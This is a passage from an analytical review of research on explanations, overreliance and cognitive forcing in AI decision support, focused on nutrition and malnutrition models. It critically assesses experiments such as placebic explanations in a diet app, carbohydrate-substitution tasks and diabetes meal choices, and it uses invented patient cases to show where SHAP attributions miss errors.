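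In an experiment outside medicine, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that explanations of individual predictions improved neither people's accuracy nor their sense of when to trust the AI. It also re-examined a study by Lai and Tan, who had reported that explanations improved both trust and decisions. People in that study tended to accept more of the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, and their decisions improved because the AI was much better at the task than they were.

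### An experiment with empty explanations in a nutrition app

If people respond to the presence of an explanation rather than its content, an empty one should work about as well as a real one. Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but conveys no information. The idea comes from a study by Langer and colleagues, who asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When that person had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when given a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and 93% agreed when given an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

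Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same thing with a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to put together a day's meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who weighs 78 kilograms and wants to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. She likes salad least of all foods and would rather eat something else, provided it doesn't affect the result too much. For each meal, the app showed a recommendation and two alternatives, and for lunch it recommended a salad.

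Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. When the app asked for personal details, the empty explanation was "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real one was that the algorithm would use them to calculate calorie and nutrient needs and draw up a plan. Both versions promised the best result from the recommended meal. The reason in the empty version was "since it was calculated by the algorithm", while the reason in the real one was that the calorie and nutrient calculation used the person's details. The real version also showed how certain the system was.

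Participants then rated how much they agreed with several statements. The table shows how many in each group of ten agreed or strongly agreed, and how many chose the salad.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Believed the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
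| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the third row, eight of the ten people who had learned nothing about the algorithm felt that they understood it, which closely fits the idea of ersatz understanding.

Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them statistically because the groups were so small. By Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts, a gap in trust as large as 2 against 9 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if explanations made no difference, and a gap as large as 0 against 4 salads would arise about 9% of the time. The study is therefore fairly convincing evidence of an effect on stated trust, but not of an effect on reliance. The equal numbers of salads in the other two groups are even weaker evidence that empty and real explanations work equally well, because with ten people in each group the true rates could easily differ by 40 percentage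 points.

The empty explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. This was relevant to the choice because the mother was willing to eat something else only if the result didn't suffer much. The group without explanations presumably never saw that promise. All four people who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise and not to the word "since".

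The reasons people gave also suggest that those with real explanations used the content sensibly, though it led them to different choices. Four of them chose the salad because the system was highly certain. Five rejected it despite the certainty, because its advantage over the alternatives seemed too small to override the mother's taste.

Eiband and colleagues deliberately gave participants a lunch choice with no clear right answer, so following the recommendation was not an error and the experiment can't show overreliance. The participants were all Germans aged 22 to 43 with a background in IT. They used a mock-up that simulated its recommendations, and they saw neither SHAP nor LIME explanations. The study is one of the few to test explanations on a dietary choice, but it is better evidence of what people say they trust than of whether they would eat the wrong meal.

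### Larger tests of empty explanations

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a study about six times as large, with 189 online participants in the United States. Participants chose the age at which a person or couple should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. They practised on ten cases and saw the correct answer after each one. A third saw only the answer, a third also saw an empty explanation, and a third also saw a real one. For someone who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. The real one was that the person would live a long time and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone was then tested on ten new cases without help.

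People who had seen real explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The difference between real and empty explanations was statistically significant. The difference between real explanations and none was significant for the bonus that participants earned but not for their average error. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or empty.

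This result supports the critics in one respect, because satisfaction ratings could not separate useful explanations from useless ones, and a developer who relied on them would learn very little. But it also goes against the critics, because the real explanations did teach people something. Shymanski and colleagues had also predicted that people would be more satisfied with the practice session if they saw empty explanations than if they saw none, but they found no significant difference. However, the participants were learning a rule from correct answers and never had to decide whether to accept a prediction that might be wrong. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes the same group's earlier experiment with chess puzzles, in which people also did better on the test after real explanations ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn") than after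 empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous").

The other studies that *Beyond Satisfaction* reviews had mixed results. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none. Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that an empty explanation for removing an online comment made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. Langer's photocopier result may therefore not carry over reliably to software.

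None of these experiments used SHAP. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations that a language model had produced from SHAP values, but the readers were also language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged a model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In one task, they correctly estimated how far off each forecast was 41.7% of the time when they had the SHAP values and the model's error statistics, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the written explanation, a difference well within chance. In a separate comparison with placebo text, the presence of text raised the judges' confidence regardless of its content. When the inputs were unlike anything in the training data, explanations appeared to make the judges less likely to flag an unreliable forecast.

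That last result is worrying if it holds for people, because a dietitian most needs a warning when a patient is unlike those in the model's training data. But two language models, both already well behind current ones, are a poor substitute for dietitians, who can examine the patient.

### Testing the model instead of explaining it

If explanations don't reliably show when a model is wrong, hospitals need some other basis for trusting it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on how a system performs when its intended users operate it, and to require good clinical trials at least for the riskier devices. They compare medical AI to drugs. A doctor can prescribe paracetamol even though researchers still disagree about exactly how it relieves pain. They point out that many doctors also know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and rely on the regulator's approval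 and the scrutiny of other experts.

Zhang and colleagues take the same position on personalized nutrition. They would put rigorous prospective validation (testing a model on new patients as they arrive) ahead of post-hoc explanation, and reserve readable models for cases where people need to understand the mechanism. Their review shows why trials matter. In a 12-week study of 81 people without a control group, a virtual coach called Paola seemed to work well. Participants lost 1.3 kilograms on average and ate a more Mediterranean diet. Bjerregaard and colleagues tested a text-message chatbot that promoted healthy eating in a randomized trial of 7,890 Danish adolescents, and it had no significant effect on their diet or weight. The programmes and participants differed too much for a direct comparison, but a developer who had only an uncontrolled study could easily be too optimistic, and SHAP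 charts would not have corrected that.

For most nutrition models, this remedy is still a proposal. Zhang and colleagues note that most AI models for cancer nutrition lack both external validation and prospective evidence that they help patients. When Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021, most AI-based devices had reached the US market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. A dietitian who trusted such a device as much as an approved drug would be trusting it too much.

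Even a good trial's main result is an average, which can hide poor accuracy in some patients. Suppose a malnutrition model is right for 890 of 1,000 patients in a trial (89%), but for only 30 of the 50 who retain fluid (60%). A dietitian treating a patient who retains fluid needs to know the 60%, not the 89%, and she can learn it from the trial only if someone analysed those patients separately. Doctors face the same problem with drugs, and knowing something about the mechanism helps them. For example, they avoid metformin, a common diabetes drug, in severe kidney failure because the kidneys clear it from the body.

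Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that clinical validation alone can't protect clinicians from losing control over the systems they use. An attribution might help with the patient with swelling. If the largest bar on the chart shows that her stable weight lowered the predicted risk, the dietitian can reject that reason because she knows fluid can hide weight loss. A critic could answer that a good dietitian would distrust the patient's weight anyway, and that someone has to show that the chart makes dietitians more likely to do so.

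A trial could settle this disagreement by giving every dietitian the model and a random half of them the attributions as well. Zhang and colleagues recommend similar designs for separating the effect of a nutrition algorithm from the effect of the monitoring and support that accompany it.

Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the prediction changes. The dietitian could enter an estimate of the patient's weight without the fluid and see the predicted risk rise. This works with any model and answers a question she actually has. But the evidence they cite for interaction is that it makes people more willing to accept an algorithm's predictions, which is no better an argument for interaction than for attributions.

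### Models simple enough to read

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote discusses another alternative to post-hoc explanation: building a model that people can interpret from the start. The points chart for hip-fracture patients is a good example, because its developers also built more complex models from the same data. *Development and validation of a machine learning–based model for diagnosing perioperative malnutrition* describes 526 patients from four hospitals in Xi'an, China. The developers trained five types of model on 385 patients from three of the hospitals and tested them on the 141 from the fourth. The chart comes from the simplest, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. XGBoost, one of the more complex models, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.

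| AUC | Three training hospitals | Fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression on the patients they were trained on, but not at the fourth hospital. The developers concluded that logistic regression was more stable across settings. It was not clearly better at the fourth hospital, where its confidence interval (0.80 to 0.92) almost completely overlapped with XGBoost's (0.79 to 0.91). But when the results are this similar, a hospital has little reason to accept a model its staff can't interpret. All the models, including the interpretable logistic regression, predicted risks that did not match the observed rates well at the fourth hospital.

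The developers used SHAP to explain XGBoost, but two of their patients show the advantage of the simpler model, logistic regression. In XGBoost, age raised a 70-year-old's score by 0.17 and lowered a 73-year-old's by 0.24. Age may really affect risk differently in different patients, or XGBoost may have fitted noise in a small dataset, and a clinician can't tell which from the charts. In the logistic regression, each extra year raises the score by the same amount for everyone. Similarly, any drop of 10 grams per litre in albumin roughly triples the odds of malnutrition, which would raise the risk for the patient in the developers' example from 19% to about 40%. A dietitian who thinks this gives too much weight to albumin can object to the model itself before it makes any predictions.

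Some evidence also suggests that people learn more from readable models. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, participants generalized much better from transparent explanations than from post-hoc ones. Babic and colleagues accept that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful measurements, which describes most malnutrition screening. They would even give up some accuracy for a readable model when it decides who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine. Readable models are harder to use with images, so LuCaPET, which aims to predict cachexia from scans, can't easily replace its model with a points chart.

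Babic and colleagues concede that people can misread a regression too, and the hip-fracture chart can be misread in several ways. The patient in the example has no chronic lung disease, no depression and a normal appetite, yet the total of 418 points appears to include 50 points for each of these. The zero on the scale is arbitrary and only the difference between "yes" and "no" matters, but a nurse could reasonably think that good mental health adds to the risk of malnutrition. A reader could also underestimate the effect of age. On the line for age, ten extra years multiply the odds by about 1.5, but the chart also includes a score for other illnesses that normally rises by one point per decade of age, and together they roughly double the odds.

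*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that explanations can seem easy to understand while leaving people with a poor grasp of whatever the explanations don't specify. In the hip-fracture study, the developers left out daily energy and protein intake because older patients may not remember accurately what they ate. A clinician who sees a line for appetite could easily assume that the chart accounts for food intake. But if a patient with a good appetite has barely eaten for days because the hospital kept postponing his operation and making him fast again, the chart adds no points for it.

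## The case that explanations help only when people engage with them

A dietitian has to read the hip-fracture chart carefully to notice that it has no line for food intake. On a busy ward, she may look at the total and move on. Some researchers think this is why explanations have had mixed results. They think a good explanation can help people judge a prediction, but people rarely put in the effort unless something makes it worthwhile or hard to avoid.

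Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, base this view on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions quickly, using rules of thumb, and only occasionally reason step by step because it is tiring. Reading the explanation for every prediction requires step-by-step reasoning each time. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general rule about how competent the AI is and when to follow it. A dietitian who has found the malnutrition scores right all week may accept Friday's score without looking at the reasons. This could also explain why empty explanations led to so much trust in Eiband's nutrition app.

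Buçinca and colleagues propose cognitive forcing, a remedy from medicine that interrupts a quick decision as someone makes it. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, and some ask doctors to explicitly rule out an alternative. They cite evidence that such measures improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases does. With an AI, the simplest version is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice.

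### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice. A person can follow the AI's advice, do the task alone or use the explanation to check the advice, and she tends to pick whichever option gives her the most benefit for the effort.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points to someone and the AI is right 80% of the time. Following the AI blindly takes no effort and earns 8 points on average. Suppose also that the person always gets the right answer by doing the task alone or checking the explanation, and that the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 1 point.

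| Points after subtracting effort | Easy task (effort of 1) | Hard task (effort of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 8 | 8 |
| Do the task alone | 9 | 4 |
| Check the explanation | 9 | 9 |

The explanation makes no difference on the easy task, because she would have done the task herself anyway. On the hard task, she would check the advice if she had an explanation and follow it blindly if she didn't. But if checking took 3 points off her score, she would earn only 7 by checking, so she would follow the advice blindly even with the explanation. The same arithmetic suggests that people will check less as models improve. When the AI is right 95% of the time, following it earns an average of 9.5 points, while checking earns only 9 even if it takes just 1 point off the score.

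Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In one of their examples, guessing the calories in a photographed meal is about as hard as checking an AI's estimate for each ingredient and adding them up.

They tested the theory in five experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI was usually 80% accurate at picking the right one. The explanation was a coloured line along the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

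In small mazes, 10 squares by 10, people accepted wrong exits about as often with the line as without it. In large ones, 50 by 50, they accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the line. There was no clear difference in medium mazes. The researchers also wrote out the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is much harder to follow. People who saw the list did no better than people who saw only the AI's answer.

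People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In another experiment, people could choose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller sum for a maze that also came with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the line in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for the written directions.

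The largest effect came from a group of only 15 people, whose line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong exit. This suggests that people readily reject bad advice when they can see at a glance that it is bad.

The line in the maze shows the AI's whole route, and anyone can see that a route through a wall is impossible. A SHAP chart offers no such check, because the chart for a wrong prediction can look as sensible as the chart for a right one. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot necessarily tell from SHAP whether a prediction is true. They also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians had no time to check feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence of clinical validation instead.

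Similar cases may be easier to use than attributions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Valerie Chen and colleagues compared highlighted features with similar examples as aids for non-experts classifying tabular data and text. Only the examples improved people's overall performance. With the tabular data, which is closer to a patient's record, people who saw highlighted features did worse than the control group. A dietitian could be shown two earlier patients with similar measurements, along with what she or her colleagues concluded about them. The experiment's tasks were not medical, so its results justify testing this approach with dietitians but don't show that it would work.

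### Replacing the carbohydrates in a meal

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on a dietary task that ordinary people could do. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the other 25%, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates, which never contained much.

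The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized and its top four replacements, with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each. The researchers intended these numbers to be comparable to SHAP output, but they are not strictly a feature attribution, because they describe the replacement and do not divide a prediction among its inputs. A careful person could tell from the ingredient list, but not from the numbers, that the AI had made a mistake. If the photograph showed rice that was missing from the list, for example, they could see the error in a few seconds.

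The best replacement was harder to identify. The researchers measured flavour similarity by dividing the number of flavour molecules that two ingredients share by the number in the two combined. They then ranked replacements by the harmonic mean of this figure and the carbohydrate reduction, which favours options that do reasonably well on both. A replacement that cuts carbohydrates by 80% and has a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.62, while one that cuts them by 95% and has a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.33. Nobody can work out these scores by looking at a plate of food, so finding the main source of carbohydrates is the fairer test of judgment.

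The analysis covered 199 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some answered without any AI. Others immediately saw the AI's advice with an ordinary explanation, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The rest used one of three cognitive forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the advice and explanation, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first. Most people tried two designs, one after the other.

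| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Found the main carbohydrate source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Found the source and the best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **Across all meals** | | | |
| Found the main carbohydrate source | 42% | 56% | 57% |
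| Found the source and the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

People working alone found the main carbohydrate source in these meals about half the time, but those who saw wrong advice with an ordinary explanation found it less than a tenth of the time. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of that loss, so people still did much worse than those working without the AI.

This experiment cannot show that the explanations caused the harm, because no group saw the advice without an explanation. The fall from 49% to 8% is the combined effect of wrong advice and an explanation. A group that saw only the wrong advice might have scored the same, lower or higher. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show that cognitive forcing worked by getting people to read the explanations. It might have worked just as well without them.

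Cognitive forcing also did not improve overall results across all meals. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with cognitive forcing. With cognitive forcing, people seem to have rejected slightly more good advice and much more bad advice, which is also how Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the result.

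If those rates held for other models, cognitive forcing would raise the share of correct answers only when the model was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a model that was wrong 10% of the time, it would lower the share by two or three percentage points. These estimates are rough because the 5-point loss on good advice could be due to chance. A hospital might also accept a few more good suggestions being rejected to avoid one dangerous mistake, such as starting full feeding in a patient at risk of refeeding syndrome.

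People reported slightly less trust in the AI with cognitive forcing (3.72 out of 5) than with ordinary explanations (3.91), but the difference was not statistically significant. They did find the system significantly more complex with cognitive forcing. According to the paper's abstract, the designs that reduced overreliance the most got the worst ratings, but ratings did not differ significantly among the three cognitive forcing designs. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to choose the wrong ingredient when the AI recommended it.

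The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. They conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised how often these people found both the source and the best replacement from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else. The evidence for an unequal benefit is fairly weak, though, because both groups gained about as much on the fairer test of finding the source, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

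When the AI recommended the wrong ingredient with an ordinary explanation, people who enjoy thinking followed it 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, who more often made a different mistake. Cognitive forcing lowered these figures to 57% and 37%. It also lowered trust among people who enjoy thinking from 3.89 to 3.56, while trust among the others stayed at 3.93.

All of this evidence comes from lay people making a dietary choice for an imaginary eater. They earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and only the top performer in each batch got a bonus, so they had little reason to check anything. Someone with diabetes planning her own dinner has more at stake, and the maze experiments suggest she would be somewhat more careful.

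### Giving people the explanation without the advice

People who read explanations properly should learn something from them. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used this as a test of engagement. Participants judged which of two meals contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three different questions on each fact, one before getting any help with it, one with help, and one afterwards.

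Each person tried three kinds of help. One was a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. The other two were included for comparison and came after people had answered. On some questions, people learned only whether they were right, and on others they also read an explanation.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of what was possible. If $a$ is the share of questions a person got right at the start and $b$ is the share later, the score is

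$$c=\begin{cases}\dfrac{b-a}{1-a} & \text{if } b>a\\[2ex]\dfrac{b-a}{a} & \text{if } b<a\\[1ex]0 & \text{if } b=a\end{cases}$$

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, because she has made half the possible improvement, while someone who falls from 50% to 25% scores −0.5. The table gives the average improvement while the AI was helping and afterwards, and the later figure shows learning. The comparison figures are for questions where people found out only whether they were right.

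| What the AI provided | People | Improvement with AI | Comparison | Learning with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation together | 251 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Advice and explanation after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved people's choices while the AI was there. Only the explanation without advice left them knowing significantly more than the comparison did. They learned about as much from it as from an explanation that followed their answer. The researchers repeated this last experiment with new participants and got the same pattern. (The paper's introduction gives their number as 300 and its results section as 270. The gender counts add up to 300.)

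The idea came partly from research on navigation. In a study by Dey and colleagues, people found their way equally well with a map that showed only their position and with one that also had turn arrows, but they learned the area better without the arrows. Similarly, a participant who gets an explanation without advice, such as that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, still has to look for the milk and work out which meal to choose.

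The result for people who answered first weakens the case for cognitive forcing, because answering first was one of the designs that had reduced overreliance in the carbohydrate experiment. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may make people think harder about what they already know and stick to it, without getting them to combine it with what the AI provides. That would fit the carbohydrate experiment, where people seemed to lose the benefit of some good advice. Sticking to her own view helps a dietitian when she has information the model lacks, such as that a patient has swollen legs, but not when the model has detected a pattern she has missed.

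These experiments did not test overreliance. The instructions said the Meal Assistant was right "most of the time but not always", but it was always right, so anyone who followed it blindly got every answer correct. The effect of a false explanation is also unclear. People who worked out an answer from a false fact might remember that fact better and repeat the mistake later. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than the rest did (0.26).

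Giving the explanation without the advice would be harder with a feature attribution. The Meal Assistant's explanations were general facts about food, but the bars in a SHAP chart add up to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the patient. A dietitian who sees all the bars can therefore work out roughly what the model predicted. A hospital could show her only the findings that the model weighted most, without numbers, and ask her to judge the risk herself, but none of these experiments tested that.

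Showing people more sometimes works better than showing them less. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. This fits the maze results, since people can check a complete solution from beginning to end.

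### Choosing meals for someone with diabetes

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, studied a decision closer to those that patients actually face. They showed 108 people without medical expertise in diabetes two meals at a time and asked which was better for keeping blood sugar stable in type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, people chose on their own, chose again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and chose a third time with one of six kinds of support:

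- a written explanation
- a picture with the foods outlined and labelled
- the AI's confidence, next to an estimate of the person's own chance of being right
- a request to rate their own confidence and the AI's
- questions from the AI for them to think about
- a chart comparing their record so far with the AI's

None of these was SHAP or LIME. The AI was a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o, which looked at the photographs.

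The clearest result combines all six groups:

| Answer before and after the AI's suggestion | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right, became wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong, became right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 281 | 264 |

When the AI was wrong, people changed 94 of their 203 initially correct answers (46%) to wrong ones. When it was right, they changed only 5% of their correct answers to wrong ones, so random changes of mind can explain very little of the effect. Overall, correct answers rose from 65% to 68%, still well below the AI's 78%. People also ignored much of the AI's good advice, changing their wrong answers to the right ones only 42% of the time when the AI was right.

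Everyone had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, as in one of the cognitive forcing designs for the carbohydrate task, but that wasn't enough to prevent overreliance. Chen and colleagues don't make it clear whether "after" means the second choice, when people had seen only the suggestion, or the third. If it means the second, the table shows that advice can mislead people even without an explanation. The carbohydrate experiment did not include that comparison.

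Some of the AI's "wrong" suggestions may also have been reasonable. The researchers classed a meal as balanced if protein supplied 20% to 32% of its calories and fat 20% to 35%. A balanced meal always ranked above an unbalanced one, and carbohydrates broke ties. For example, a 400-kilocalorie turkey sandwich might get 25% of its calories from protein, 30% from fat and 45% from carbohydrates, while a 400-kilocalorie plate of salmon and vegetables gets 35%, 40% and 25%. The sandwich ranks higher under this rule, although it has 45 grams of carbohydrate and the salmon plate has 25. The AI was instructed to consider fibre and the type of carbohydrate, which are not part of the rule. A person who switched from the sandwich to the salmon on the AI's advice would count as overreliant, though many dietitians would probably approve of the switch.

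It is much harder to tell which kinds of support helped, because the paper contradicts itself:

| Support | Effect on accuracy in the abstract | In the results section | In the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Improved it | Apparently no significant effect | Improved it |
| Labelled picture | Not mentioned | Improved it (p = 0.018) | No significant effect |
| Confidence estimates | Improved it | Improved it (p = 0.004) | Improved it |
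| Rating confidence | May have reduced it | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Questions from the AI | May have reduced it | No significant effect | Improved it, in one passage |
| Performance chart | Improved it | Borderline (p = 0.092) | Borderline |

The results section lists the labelled picture twice, once among the designs that improved accuracy and once among those that didn't. The second entry has the written explanation's score, so the researchers probably meant to list the written explanation there. If so, the results contradict the abstract's claim that written explanations helped.

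The ratings have similar problems. According to the text, trust fell significantly among people who got questions from the AI, but in the table of results the same fall appears under the performance chart. The text also says that the written explanation made the system seem more complex, but the rating went up on a scale from 1 ("very complex") to 7 ("very simple"), so people found it simpler. Finally, the text describes a significant increase in engagement for four of the six designs, but the measure in the table went down for those designs.

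Only the confidence estimates improved accuracy in all three parts of the paper, but that result is also flawed. To estimate a person's chance of being right, the researchers gave the language model the person's earlier choices and the correct answer to the current question. A low estimate could therefore hint to someone that the meal they would normally choose was wrong. A real app could not do this because it would not know the correct answer. Chen and colleagues count confidence estimates as a form of cognitive forcing, whereas Buçinca and colleagues treated a note about the AI's confidence as part of an ordinary explanation. With 18 people in each group and so many inconsistencies, the experiment gives no good reason to prefer any of the six designs.

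### Effort among clinicians and in teams

The dietary experiments did not require participants to have clinical training, but wrong AI suggestions can mislead trained professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

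The study tested the effect of suggestions, not attributions, in breast imaging. Still, it fits the idea that people form a general rule about an AI and then apply it, since the radiologists had just seen ten good suggestions in a row. A dietitian could form a similar rule during her first week with a new malnutrition score. Experience partly protected the radiologists, perhaps because experts can check a mammogram with less effort.

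Cognitive forcing has also failed outside nutrition. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence in psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations. The designs worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Someone made to pause for 30 seconds may not use the time to think about the patient.

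Colleagues may also affect whether people check an AI's output. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a group whose members can see whether others check. Making checks easier did not stop overreliance from spreading, because people still copied colleagues who didn't check. Making checks visible to others worked better, as did weakening the influence of colleagues who skipped them. The simulated people follow simple rules, so the result is only a hypothesis about real teams. A nutrition department could easily test it by recording next to each malnutrition score whether a dietitian has compared the main reasons for the score with the patient's record.

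## Can an attribution show that a dietary prediction is wrong?

A dietitian who checks the reasons given for a malnutrition score against the patient's record can catch an error only if it shows up in those reasons. Only some errors do, as three invented patients illustrate. Each patient's dietitian has the time and will to check, so lack of effort can't explain a missed error.

### A mistyped weight

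A nurse enters a weight of 48 kilograms for a man who weighs 84 and is 1.75 metres tall. He weighed 85 kilograms three months ago, so the software calculates a BMI of 15.7 instead of 27.4 and a weight loss of 44% instead of 1%. The model puts his risk of malnutrition at 85%, against an average of 20%. The attribution assigns 35 percentage points of the difference to weight loss and 28 to BMI. The dietitian sees the 44% weight loss listed, goes to the man's bed and finds that he is sturdy and eating lunch.

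Here the attribution works as its supporters hope, because the chart puts the false inputs at the top. But she notices the error mainly because of the printed value. She would also have noticed a 44% loss in a plain list of inputs, and a simple software check could have flagged it before the model ran.

A smaller typo is harder to spot. If the nurse had entered 78, the chart would show a loss of 8% in three months. *GLIM consensus approach to diagnosis of malnutrition* (Jensen, Cederholm and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating a loss of more than 5% within six months as a sign of malnutrition. (GLIM, the Global Leadership Initiative on Malnutrition, is a joint project of four clinical nutrition societies.) The bar for weight loss would look like a good reason for the flag, and the dietitian would have to weigh him again to discover the error.

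An attribution is also more likely to expose a false alarm than a missed case. If a nurse enters 84 kg for a thin woman who weighs 48 kg, her score will be low, and dietitians who start with the patients above a threshold, as at Mount Sinai, may never open her chart.

### Fluid that hides muscle loss

A 62-year-old woman with cirrhosis weighs 64 kilograms, the same as six months ago. She is 1.65 metres tall, with a normal BMI of 23.5. But over those six months she has lost a lot of muscle while fluid has collected in her abdomen. The model has no input for fluid or muscle. It gives her a risk of 12%, and the chart shows that her steady weight and normal BMI lowered that estimate.

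*GLIM criteria for the diagnosis of malnutrition in patients with cirrhosis* describes a way to estimate her weight without the fluid. Clinicians subtract 5% for mild fluid in the abdomen, 10% for moderate and 15% for severe. If hers is severe, her weight without the fluid is about 54 kilograms. Her BMI is then just under 20 and she has lost 15% of her weight, and either finding would meet a GLIM criterion. According to the review, nobody has validated this correction, so a model that used it would have only a rough guess of her weight as input.

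Every bar on her chart is accurate. Her recorded weight is steady, and the model did lower her risk because of it. A second woman with the same recorded values but no fluid would get an identical chart, and her low score would be right. Their charts are no help in telling the two women apart, but a dietitian can do it at once by looking at their abdomens.

A bar labelled "steady weight" would prompt her to check for fluid only if she already knew that fluid can hide weight loss. More measurements wouldn't necessarily help. According to *A Narrative Review of the Diagnosis and Treatment of Sarcopenia and Malnutrition*, swollen legs can make the calf measurements of people with heart failure look normal, so a model that used calf circumference could add another falsely reassuring bar to the chart.

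Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that weight loss and BMI are hard to use in patients with excess fluid. They say that clinicians should assess all five GLIM criteria before ruling out malnutrition: weight loss, low BMI, low muscle mass, reduced food intake or absorption, and inflammation or disease burden. By that standard, a low score from a model with no measure of muscle cannot rule out malnutrition. A SHAP chart would not show this omission, because it includes only the model's inputs.

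### Low albumin and other plausible reasons

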